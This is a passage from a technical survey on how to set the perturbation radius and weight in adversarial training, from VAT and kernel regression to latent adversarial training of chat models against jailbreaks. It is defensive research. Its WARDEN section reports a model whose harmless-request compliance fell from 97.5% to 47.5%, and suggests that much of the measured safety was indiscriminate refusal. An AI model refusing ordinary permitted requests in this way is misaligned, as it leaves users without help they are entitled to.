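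Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved the case λ = 1 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showing that averaging the clean and adversarial losses amounts, at small radii, to penalising the dual norm of the loss gradient with weight ε/2. In the ℓ2 norm, this is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data by making classifiers less sensitive to their inputs. Training on FGSM examples corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) applies an ℓ1 penalty directly, to the gradient of each output instead of the gradient of the loss.

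A robust term can also grow in proportion to the radius without using labels. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) analyses training that penalises the distance ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ between the network's raw outputs. Like a divergence, this distance is zero at δ = 0, but it has a sharp corner there instead of a flat bottom. If the ball is small enough for the network to be linear inside it, the largest distance is ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian J, the largest factor by which the network stretches a small input change. Squaring the distance would restore the ε² rule.

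| Robust term added to the clean loss | Leading penalty at small ε | Quantity to keep constant when ε changes |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between predictions (VAT, TRADES) | ½λε² × curvature | λε² |
| Increase in the label loss | λε × dual norm of the gradient | λε |
| Whole adversarial label loss | λε × dual norm of the gradient, plus λ × clean loss | λε/(1 + λ) |
| Distance between raw outputs | λε × operator norm of the Jacobian | λε |

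Even where merging works, the best merged value may not carry over to another input size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for many standard architectures at the start of training, the loss increase from a fixed change per pixel grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. With the same λ and ℓ∞ radius, the initial penalty would therefore be about seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, stronger regularisation reduced this dependence on input size and eventually removed it.

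### Where merging fails

The expansions describe the loss very close to the clean image. The logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the score in favour of the correct label, shows how quickly they become inaccurate farther away. If the weight vector has length 1, m is also the distance to the decision boundary, and an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can lower it by up to ε.

At m = 2, the clean loss is 0.127. A perturbation of size 0.1 raises it by about 0.0125, and one of size 2, which takes the input to the boundary, raises it by 0.566. If only the product λε mattered, a weight of 20 at radius 0.1 would give the same penalty as a weight of 1 at radius 2. The penalty at radius 0.1 is only 20 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.249, less than half of 0.566, because the loss gets steeper toward the boundary and the small perturbation covers only the flatter part.

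A larger weight could make up the difference for this one input, but the necessary weight depends on where each input starts:

| Score m | Loss increase at ε = 0.1 | Loss increase at ε = 2 | Weight at ε = 0.1 that would match ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (misclassified) | 0.0886 | 1.891 | 21 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.0513 | 1.434 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.566 | 45 |
| 6 | 0.00026 | 0.0157 | 60 |

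No single weight reproduces the larger radius. A weight of 45 would match the penalty on the input at m = 2, but it would penalise the misclassified input about twice as heavily as training at ε = 2 does. Changing the radius therefore changes both the overall size of the penalty and which inputs it concentrates on.

Another problem with real networks is that training changes the function inside the ball. A small radius with a large weight encourages the network to be flat right next to the training images, but the network can still be steep a little further out. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* repeats the objection from earlier work that penalising sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the model only very near the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report a related weakness, that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images.

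Papers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that higher-order terms could dominate at a finite radius, but they found that average gradient size closely matched measured vulnerability and that gradient penalties helped even against iterative attacks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* concludes that penalising the input gradient doesn't protect sufficiently against such attacks. The two findings are compatible if a gradient penalty protects less than PGD training but still gives some protection, and the difference in protection should grow with the radius.

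The recent paper *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* fits this pattern. It tries to replace the attack with a penalty on the network's response along a small set of directions, which it recomputes at every step. For 784-dimensional inputs, these directions span only seven dimensions, yet removing the part of an adversarial perturbation that lies in their span eliminates about two-thirds of its effect. An epoch takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. At large radii, however, multi-step adversarial training produces substantially more robust networks.

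A user can quickly check whether merging is reasonable for a given network by measuring the robust term at ε and at ε/2 on a batch of images. If it is, the worst-case divergence should fall by a factor of 4, and the increase in label loss by a factor of 2. In the logistic model with m = 2, going from ε = 2 to ε = 1 reduces the divergence by a factor of 4.9 and the loss increase by a factor of 3.0, so the quadratic and linear approximations are both already poor, the linear one more so. The check applies only to the network measured, since training with the other setting would produce a different one.

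Merging is the wrong simplification when the aim is robustness at a stated radius, even when the check looks good, because a larger weight at a smaller radius can't guarantee protection at the stated radius. Merging suits methods like VAT, where the main aim is accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Tuning the radius alone

Miyato and colleagues chose a weight of 1 based on both theory and experiments. On MNIST with all labels, they varied the radius ε with the weight fixed at 1, then varied the weight at radii of 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 1 worked best, and they kept it for every later benchmark.

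The best radius on fully labelled MNIST was 2.0, which gave a test error of 0.64%, compared with 1.11% without the penalty and 0.71% for adversarial training on labels in the same norm. VAT's test error was 6.8% on SVHN with 1,000 labels and 14.9% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Replacing the worst direction with a random one raised these errors to 8.4% and 18.6%.

These results show that tuning ε alone can work well, but not that the radius was small enough for the expansion to hold. At the best radius for CIFAR-10, the perturbed images were close to unrecognisable, and larger radii over-regularised the network. Miyato and colleagues warn that the two settings cannot be merged when ε is relatively large. They recommend searching for the best pair in that case and tuning ε first otherwise. One practical reason to start with ε is that the penalty's strength scales with the square of the radius,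 so the range they searched for MNIST with few labels, from 0.05 to 10, covers a factor of 40,000 in λε².

The random-direction baseline also shows that a weight of 1 suits VAT but not consistency penalties in general. A random perturbation of length ε gives an average penalty of ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue of H, whereas VAT's penalty uses the largest eigenvalue. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, the random penalty could be up to 784 times smaller on average. The baseline's best weight at ε = 2 was 7. Even with that weight and nine random perturbations averaged per update, it performed worse than VAT, so adjusting the penalty's strength could not compensate for a worse choice of direction.

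Mayer, Paul and Timofte (2019), in *Adversarial Feature Distribution Alignment for Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept the rule when they reimplemented VAT as a baseline, fixing the weight at 1 and searching for ε on validation data. The best ε was 3.5 on SVHN and 8 on CIFAR-10 regardless of the number of labels, even though VAT's error on SVHN fell from 18.3% with 150 labels to 5.9% with 1,000. (This 8 is an ℓ2 length on rescaled images and is unrelated to 8/255.) Two other methods in the study, which have no adversarial radius, needed a search over weights from 1 to 100.

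However, the best radius can change with the number of labels. In their 2015 experiments on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues chose ε from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 when they had 100 labels, and from 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 when they had 600 or more. Whichever values they selected, λε² differed by a factor of at least 14 between the two cases. A user whose labelled set grows considerably should therefore repeat the search, even if the weight stays at 1.

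### Tuning the weight, or both

In *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019) fixed the radius and tuned the weight. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. They set ε to 0.03 or 0.003 depending on the dataset, using the smaller value where the input features had a smaller norm. The tuned weight was 1.2 on one citation network and 0.8 on another. Rescaling the features changes what a given ε means because the radius has the same units as the input, which the weight on the divergence does not.

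On the same two citation networks, Deng and colleagues report that validation accuracy was not sensitive to ε between 0.01 and 0.1. If λε² determined the result, moving ε across that range would change the penalty by a factor of 100, and tuning the weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would be pointless. Either the penalty's strength hardly mattered in this range or the expansion did not apply. The first explanation is plausible because the whole benefit was small. On the first network, accuracy rose from 81.5% without VAT to 83.4% with their version.

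Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021), in *Can't Fool Me*, varied both settings for a transformer that assigns topics to YouTube videos. They added an adversarial loss on the labels, with an ℓ2 radius on the video and audio features. The validation score peaked at ε = 0.5 when the weight was fixed at 1, and at a weight of 1 when ε was fixed at 0.5. Because they varied one setting at a time, these results can't show whether other pairs would do equally well. By the first-order formula, the effective strength at the peak is 1 × 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25. A weight of 5 at ε = 0.3 has the same strength, as does plain adversarial training at ε = 0.25. If the radius and weight could be merged, all three would score about the same, but testing this would require a run with neither a weight of 1 nor ε = 0.5.

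Choudhary and colleagues also chose the pair by its score on clean validation videos, which is a poor measure of robustness. At the chosen values, average precision rose only from 92.0% to 92.4% on clean test videos, but from 72.9% to 82.0% on adversarial ones.

A single radius is sometimes not enough. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) keeps VAT's penalty with weight 1 and radius ε, but also uses the direction VAT finds to generate artificial examples at a separate distance C. The network learns to treat these examples as belonging to none of the real classes, which pulls the decision boundary into regions with little data. The examples are useful only near the boundary, so the method discards any that the network still classifies confidently.

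This method also needs more than the quadratic expansion, in which moving forwards or backwards along the top eigenvector changes the predictions equally. Kim and colleagues show that for logistic regression the next term, which grows with ε³, makes the divergence larger when moving towards the decision boundary. With a score of 2 and ε = 2, the exact divergence is 0.33 towards the boundary and 0.13 away from it. Their method therefore tries both signs and keeps the more damaging one.

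They tested both radii on MNIST with 100 labels, changing one while the other stayed at its best value:

| Radius varied | Values | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε, for the VAT penalty (C = 2) | 1, 1.5, 2, 4 | 97.9%, 98.9%, 98.6%, 95.7% |
| C, for the artificial examples (ε = 1.5) | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 89.5%, 98.9%, 98.8%, 98.6% |

Too large an ε smooths the network too much, while too small a C places the artificial examples among the real digits. Kim and colleagues recommend an ε slightly smaller than C. Giving both radii the same value would lose little accuracy in this experiment if that value were 2, since ε = 2 with C = 2 still reached 98.6%. A shared value of 1 would probably do much worse, because C = 1 alone lowered accuracy by more than nine points.

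## Can a price on perturbation size or a default from theory replace a tuned radius?

Merging the radius with the weight still leaves one number to tune. Putting a price on perturbation size avoids tuning the radius ε directly, because the radius then follows from the price. This makes the attack easier to solve, but the user still has to choose the price. For models that are simple enough, theory can instead give a formula for ε. These formulas do well in linear and kernel regression when the aim is accurate prediction on clean data, but they rely on properties that deep networks lack.

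### From a radius to a price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put a price γ on the squared length of each perturbation. For each training example the adversary solves

$$\varphi_\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta}\;\big\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\big\}$$

and training minimises the average of φ. Lagrange duality connects this to a radius. Suppose the adversary may perturb n examples by any δ₁, …, δₙ whose mean squared length is at most ε². Then for any price γ ≥ 0,

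$$\frac1n\sum_i L(x_i+\delta_i)\;\le\;\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_i\big[L(x_i+\delta_i)-\gamma\|\delta_i\|_2^2\big]\;\le\;\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\gamma(x_i)$$

The first step adds γ times the unused budget, which is never negative. The second holds because φ is a maximum. If ε² equals the mean squared length of the perturbations that are optimal for γ, both inequalities become equalities, so no other perturbations with the same average budget do more damage. Every γ therefore gives the solution for some radius, but that radius depends on the network, so the user learns its final value only after training.

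The budget applies to the average over the dataset, so the adversary can perturb some examples more than others. Perturbations that each stay within ε also satisfy the average budget, so the bound also covers the usual fixed radius. Sinha and colleagues state the result for a more general adversary, which can shift the whole data distribution within a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving probability from one to the other. They prove that the right-hand side, with the best choice of γ, exactly equals the worst case in that ball.

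### A one-dimensional example

Take a model that predicts wx for a target y, with squared loss and an error of r = wx − y on the clean input. At price γ the adversary maximises

$$(r+w\delta)^2-\gamma\delta^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = wr/(γ − w²), which is the maximum when γ > w². With w = 1 and r = 0.5, the best perturbation is 0.1 at γ = 6, 0.5 at γ = 2 and 2 at γ = 1.25. At γ = 1 or below, the loss grows faster than the penalty, so the perturbation grows without bound. The implied radius is very sensitive to γ near this limit.

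With a second example at r = 0.1 and γ still at 2, the perturbations are 0.5 and 0.1, their mean squared length is 0.13, and the implied radius is √0.13 ≈ 0.36. If training then halves w to 0.5 while the errors stay the same, the perturbations shrink to 0.14 and 0.03 and the implied radius drops to 0.10. The radius drops even though γ is unchanged, because the network is flatter and a given perturbation raises the loss less.

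A user who needs protection at a particular radius has to train with one price γ, measure the resulting radius, and try another price. An algorithm could adjust the price after each step to reach a target radius ε, as constrained training does with the penalty weight, but the user would then have to choose ε. Sinha and colleagues do not prescribe a radius. On MNIST they set γ to 0.04 times the average norm of an image, or about 0.37, so the factor of 0.04 still has to be chosen.

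### What a high enough price makes possible

The main reason to use a price, even though it must also be chosen, is that a high price makes the worst-case search easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most s per unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most s, while subtracting the penalty γ‖δ‖² adds a downward curvature of 2γ. When 2γ > s, the adversary's objective is strongly concave, with a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. In the example above, s = 2w², which gives the condition γ > w² again. Under a fixed radius, the search can have many local peaks, and an attack may stop at one that isn't the highest.

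This works only if the loss is smooth. The slope of a ReLU unit, the most common kind, jumps at zero, so no finite s exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and recommend smooth alternatives such as ELU units. Their MNIST network used ELUs, and at the chosen penalty weight the search objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Training used 15 ascent steps per example, and in their implementation it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

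An exact maximum also gives a certificate. For a given set of test examples and any ε, the average loss under the worst perturbations of length up to ε is at most γε² plus the average of φ. In the example with w = 1 and γ = 2, the average of φ is 0.26, so the certificate at ε = 0.2 is 2 × 0.04 + 0.26 = 0.34, while the true average loss at that fixed radius is 0.29. The bound is tightest at the radius that γ implies. It limits the loss rather than the share of wrong answers, and it holds only if the search has found the maximum. For new data from the same source, the bound has an extra error term that shrinks as 1/√n. Sinha and colleagues concede that this version may be too loose for security-critical uses, and they leave the error term out of their plots.

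To compare their method with FGSM-style and PGD training, they trained at their chosen price, measured the radius it implied, and used that radius for the other methods. All the networks had at least 99% clean accuracy on MNIST. The priced method was the most robust to PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, except at large attack sizes, where it did worse than the others. A large radius needs a low price, which makes the objective no longer concave and the search only a heuristic. The method is therefore best suited to small perturbations.

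### A formula for the radius in linear regression

Linear regression needs no search at all. Let β be the coefficients and r = y − xᵀβ the error on one example. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by δᵀβ. By the definition of the dual norm, this change is at most ε‖β‖\* in size, and the adversary can always choose its sign to make the error larger. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\beta\big)^2=\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

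With β = (2, −1), r = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is 3 for this β. The squared error therefore rises from 0.25 to (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)² = 0.64.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this formula to compare adversarial training with the lasso, which adds λ‖β‖₁ to the mean squared error and sets many coefficients to zero. Expanding the square for an ℓ∞ adversary and averaging over the data gives

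$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\,\overline{|r|}\;\|\beta\|_1\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_1^2$$

where the bar denotes the mean over the data. The middle term is a lasso penalty whose weight, 2ε times the mean absolute error, comes partly from the data. On a set of medical records from 442 diabetes patients, the coefficients from the two methods were almost indistinguishable as the penalty varied.

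This also explains why a good radius need not depend on the noise level. In the lasso, λ must be large enough to stop the model fitting noise, so noisier data need a larger λ, but the user rarely knows the noise level. In adversarial training, noisier data leave larger errors, which raise the effective weight without any change to ε. The square-root lasso, an earlier method, has the same advantage. It minimises the root-mean-square error plus λ‖β‖₁, and squaring that objective gives the expression above with the root-mean-square error in place of the mean absolute error.

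Ribeiro and colleagues make this precise with bounds on the prediction error. If X is the matrix of inputs and e the vector of noise, their bounds require

$$\lambda_{\text{lasso}}>\frac{3\,\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon>\frac{3\,\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1}$$

Doubling the noise doubles the first threshold but leaves the second unchanged, because its numerator and denominator both double. For Gaussian noise and p features with values up to M, setting ε proportional to M√(log p / n) is enough.

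The scale of the noise cancels in the ratio ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, so the user can replace the unknown e with random Gaussian numbers. For 400 observations of 1,000 features with values of ±1, the ratio is roughly 0.22. The theorem's factor of 3 would then give a radius of about 0.65, which turned out to be too cautious in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues used a factor of 0.5 instead, which gives a radius of about 0.11 in this example. On wheat genetics data, their default predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. The default avoids a search for each dataset, but they chose the factor of 0.5 by experiment, and it is one-sixth of the proven one.

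The theory also shows which radii are worth trying. With more features than observations, every radius below a certain threshold gives the same model, the one with the smallest coefficients among those that fit the data perfectly. Above a second threshold, ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁ for an ℓ∞ adversary, all the coefficients are zero. A user can compute both thresholds from the data before tuning. The transition can be abrupt. With a single observation where y = 1 and x has length 1, both thresholds for an ℓ2 adversary equal 1, so a radius of 0.99 gives a perfect fit and a radius of 1.01 gives a model that always predicts zero.

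### Perturbing the features of a kernel

Kernel methods extend linear regression to curved functions. They map each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, often of infinite dimension, and fit a function f that is linear in φ(x). The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) and measures how similar the two inputs are. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) perturb φ(x) instead of x, so the closed form carries over. The worst squared error is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the feature space.

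For kernels with k(x, x) = 1, such as the Gaussian kernel, their default radius is proportional to 1/√n. The usual alternative, kernel ridge regression, adds λ‖f‖² to the mean squared error. According to their bounds, the best λ is proportional to (σ/R)/√n, where σ is the noise size and R is the norm of the true function. If the user sets λ without knowing σ/R, the error bound grows with σ² + R² instead of σR. For σ = 0.1 and R = 1, σ² + R² is 1.01 and σR is 0.1.

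Their algorithm shows where the missing information comes from. It solves a series of reweighted ridge regressions and recomputes the ridge weight after each one. Their update works out to

$$\lambda=\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\,\frac{\overline{|r|}}{\|f\|}$$

The mean error replaces σ, and the norm of the fitted function replaces R. With ε = 0.05, a mean error of 0.2 and ‖f‖ = 2, the weight is 0.0075. If the mean error triples, the weight rises to 0.0175.

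Ribeiro and colleagues compared the default with cross-validated ridge regression on five datasets. They tuned the kernel's width by cross-validation for both methods, so the default reduced the search from 20 combinations to 5. The scores below are R², the share of variance the model explains, on clean test data and under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1. A negative score means the model predicts worse than always predicting the mean.

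| Dataset | Default radius: clean, attacked | Cross-validated ridge: clean, attacked | Fixed feature radius of 0.1: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 0.70, 0.58 | 0.68, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.38, 0.20 | 0.38, 0.15 | 0.32, 0.17 |
| US crime | 0.65, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.45, 0.36 |
| Abalone | 0.57, 0.13 | 0.57, −0.16 | 0.38, 0.30 |
| Wine | 0.39, 0.06 | 0.38, −0.17 | 0.16, 0.11 |

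The default matched cross-validation on clean data from every dataset. It was also more robust, although the score ranges overlap on the two smallest datasets, pollution and diabetes. On the abalone and wine data, which have thousands of examples, a fixed radius of 0.1 resisted the attack better than the default but predicted much less well on clean inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend the shrinking radius only for clean data. For robustness, they suggest a fixed radius proportional to the expected attack size.

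The default does worse than cross-validation when the target function is not smooth. In simulations with the common Matérn-5/2 kernel, the test error on a smooth target fell by a factor of about 12 with both methods for every tenfold increase in data. On a non-smooth target, it fell by a factor of 4.3 with cross-validation and 2.3 with the default. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but at these rates the gap would keep widening as the data grow.

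A feature radius also protects against input perturbations, by an amount that depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−g‖x − x′‖²), the squared feature distance between x and x + δ is 2 − 2exp(−g‖δ‖²). A feature radius of 0.1 therefore covers every input change of ℓ2 length up to about 0.07 when g = 1, but only up to about 0.007 when g = 100. The feature ball also contains points that correspond to no input, so the adversary in training is stronger than any real one.

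In these experiments, training on feature perturbations gave more robustness than training on input perturbations. The input version scored only 0.21 on the crime data under the same attack, the same as ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that it is harder to optimise. The comparison is difficult to interpret because their paper gives the input radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.

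### Why these defaults do not carry over to deep networks

The closed forms depend on the prediction being linear in what the adversary perturbs. One norm, ‖β‖\* or ‖f‖, then determines the worst change for every example. In a deep network, the worst change differs from one input to the next, and finding it takes a search that may fail. The noise argument also relies on linearity, because it compares the radius with how well a function of limited norm can fit pure noise. Ribeiro and colleagues say their kernel method is not intended for neural networks, though they hope it will inspire methods for them.

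A more basic obstacle is that the defaults are meant to guard against noise rather than attacks. They shrink as the dataset grows because more data leave less noise, but collecting more images doesn't reduce an attacker's ability to alter one. Even in a linear model, such a default would therefore be the wrong radius for defending against a known threat.

Even without a theorem, a rule of thumb can set a network's radius from the data. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) train regression networks with a separate radius for each example, equal to a multiple of the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They draw random perturbations within that radius and penalise a change in the output only when it exceeds the difference between the example's label and its neighbour's. For instance, if a house's nearest neighbour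 is 0.6 away and sells for $2,000 more, a multiple of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.3, and output changes of up to $2,000 go unpenalised. The radius is smaller where the data are denser, but the user still has to choose the multiple and a penalty weight λ.

### A second radius for language models

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses the same duality to weight training examples. Its method, WARDEN, builds on CAT and related methods, which average the loss over all attacked prompts. WARDEN instead gives more weight to the prompts where the attack does the most damage. A second adversary chooses the weights, and a new radius limits their KL divergence from equal weighting.

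By duality, the best weights are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(μ + κ)), where Lᵢ is the loss on prompt i, μ is the price of moving away from equal weights, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. (The paper writes μ as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the penalty weight.) For four prompts with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest prompt gets 33% of the weight when μ + κ = 5 and 71% when μ + κ = 1, compared with 25% under equal weighting.

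Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty and accept whatever radius results. In WARDEN's "optimised" version, the user fixes the radius and the algorithm solves for the penalty on every batch, which takes little compute because the problem has only one variable. This worked much better than a fixed penalty in tests on the chat model Mistral-7B, where the base method was CAPO, a relative of CAT that needs no utility data. The average attack success rate over four kinds of attack was 20.6% when the algorithm solved for the penalty, 36.9% when training adjusted it gradually from 5, and 44.1% with plain CAPO. With the penalty fixed at 5, the rate was 53.6%, so a poorly chosen fixed penalty was worse than no reweighting.

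However, WARDEN keeps all the settings of the method it builds on, including the perturbation radius and the utility weight, and adds more. The user must also choose the KL radius, κ and how to handle the price, and the gradual version needs a starting price and a learning rate. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tuned these separately for each model and base method, with KL radii from 0.05 to 0.8 and κ from 0.053 to 0.5. With CAPO on Mistral-7B, the ASR was lowest at a KL radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger values. They list the extra settings as a limitation.

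The benefit also varied. Adding the optimised version of WARDEN to CAT lowered the average ASR on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.8%, with a small loss of general ability. Adding it to CAPO on Zephyr-7B lowered the ASR from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so much of the apparent safety may be indiscriminate refusal. Smaller differences are hard to trust because the tests used only 40 harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the publicly released CAT model had an average ASR of 1.3%, while one that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained with the public code had 6.3%. That gap between two CAT models is larger than the improvement from adding the optimised version of WARDEN, which lowered the ASR from 6.3% to 4.5%.

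## In what units should a perturbation of hidden activations be measured?

The hidden activations of a neural network have no fixed scale, so a perturbation of radius 2 can be tiny in one model and overwhelming in another. This problem doesn't arise with pixel values, which have a fixed scale, or with a Gaussian kernel, whose feature vectors all have the same length.

Activation size depends on the model and the layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. LAT usually perturbs this vector, which tends to get longer with depth. If a token's vector has length 2 after the embedding layer and length 60 at layer 24, a change of length 6 is three times as long as the first vector and a tenth as long as the second. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes LAT with the same ℓ2 limit of 6.0 for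 the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 for three models, at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth. Matching relative depth makes the layers more comparable across models, but their activations can still differ in length.

Size also varies between tokens. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a family of language models, notes that the lengths of word embeddings differ between words and between models. The variation is greater in models with billions of parameters and made adversarial training somewhat unstable. The paper normalises the embeddings before perturbing them and reports a substantial improvement, although in its experiments on a standard set of language tasks it applies the method only to its largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

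Even within one layer, some neurons vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a distance that adjusts for each neuron's typical range, but found no clear difference from the plain norm. They trained with several radii, which could have compensated for any difference in overall scale. Their result suggests that differences between neurons mattered little in those experiments, but it doesn't show that a radius tuned on one model will suit another.

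### Training can enlarge the activations

With a fixed radius, training can also make the perturbation harmless without making the model robust. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ax, and output bh. If a = 1 and b = 2, changing h by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2. If training moves the weights to a = 10 and b = 0.2, the network gives the same output as before for every input, but changing h by 0.1 now changes the output by only 0.02. This lowers the loss under latent attack without changing how the output responds to changes in x.

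Most transformers make this even easier, because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If the stream becomes ten times longer, the rescaling shrinks a perturbation of fixed length about tenfold, and the next layer's weights don't have to change.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, foresaw this problem for word embeddings. They replaced the embedding $v_k$ of each word k with

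$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word j in the training texts. Every entry of the embedding then has mean 0 and variance 1 over those texts, however large the original embeddings become. The only remaining way to reduce the effect of a perturbation is to make the classifier less sensitive to it.

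Normalisation also makes the radius ε easier to interpret. The embeddings for IMDB, a set of film reviews, had 256 entries, so a normalised embedding has a typical length of √256 = 16. A review of average length has 239 words, and its embeddings joined end to end have a length of about 247. The radius of 5.0 that worked well on IMDB is therefore about 2% of the length of the whole input. Virtual adversarial training reduced the test error from 7.4% to 5.9%. ε still needs tuning, but normalisation prevents changes in the scale of the embeddings from changing the meaning of ε during training.

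Fine-tuning a chat model leaves less room for such rescaling. Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, and they added these only to the transformer's linear layers. Training therefore does not change the token embeddings that their attack perturbs. In LAT, the perturbed activations come from earlier layers that training does change, so the model could in principle still rescale them. A user can check for this with little extra computation by recording the average activation length at each attacked layer during training. If the length grows while the radius stays fixed, part of the apparent robustness may come from the larger activations.

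### A radius relative to length

Xhonneux and colleagues express ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. If the average is 1.2, then ε = 0.05 allows each embedding to move by up to 0.06. Because ε is relative to the model's embedding scale, the user no longer has to search over several orders of magnitude for each new model.

Setting the radius as a fraction of the average embedding length does not entirely remove the need to search for a good value. "Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" used 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, its main text gives 0.1, while its appendix lists 0.3 for CAT. The best fraction may depend on how sensitive the model is, and embedding length doesn't determine that. Using the average also lets short embeddings change proportionally more than long ones.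 With an average length of 1 and ε = 0.05, an embedding of length 0.5 can move by 10% of its length, while one of length 2 can move by 2.5%.

AWP, the weight-perturbation method, uses a relative limit for each layer. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) limits the perturbation v of the weights w in layer l to

$$\|v_l\|\le r\,\|w_l\|$$

(The paper writes r as γ, which is unrelated to the perturbation price.) It gives two reasons for a relative limit. Weights differ in size from layer to layer, so no single absolute limit suits them all. Also, as in the one-unit example, multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the network's output. A relative limit scales with the weights. If a layer's weights have norm 20 and r = 0.005, the perturbation can have norm up to 0.1. After the weights are multiplied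 by 10, the limit becomes 1.0, and a perturbation 10 times larger has the same effect as before.

One value of r replaces a separate limit for every layer. On CIFAR-10, values between 0.001 and 0.005 notably improved robustness for plain adversarial training and for TRADES, though the best value differed. With r = 0.005, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 against 20-step PGD rose from 52.8% to 55.4%. At r = 0.02, robustness fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that small perturbations help and large ones hurt, and suggests that large ones make the network use too much of its capacity to resist changes to its weights.

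The same rule would work for activations. For token t at layer l, with activation h, the limit would be ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r‖h‖₂. At r = 0.02, a token whose activation has length 50 could move by 1, and one of length 200 by 4. The user should recompute these lengths during training, because a limit based on the original model's activations is an absolute radius once training starts, and the perturbations would have less effect if the activations grew.

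The relative size of a perturbation describes its strength only if its direction is also known. In the AWP experiments, random weight perturbations had to be as large as the weights (r = 1) to flatten the loss as much as adversarial ones did at r = 0.005. In high dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient, and with 4,096 dimensions the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64. The method in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), for example, trains on normalised random perturbations of hidden activations. This avoids the computation needed for an attack, but the method's perturbation sizes are not comparable with those of LAT.

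### Perturbing a generative model's latent space

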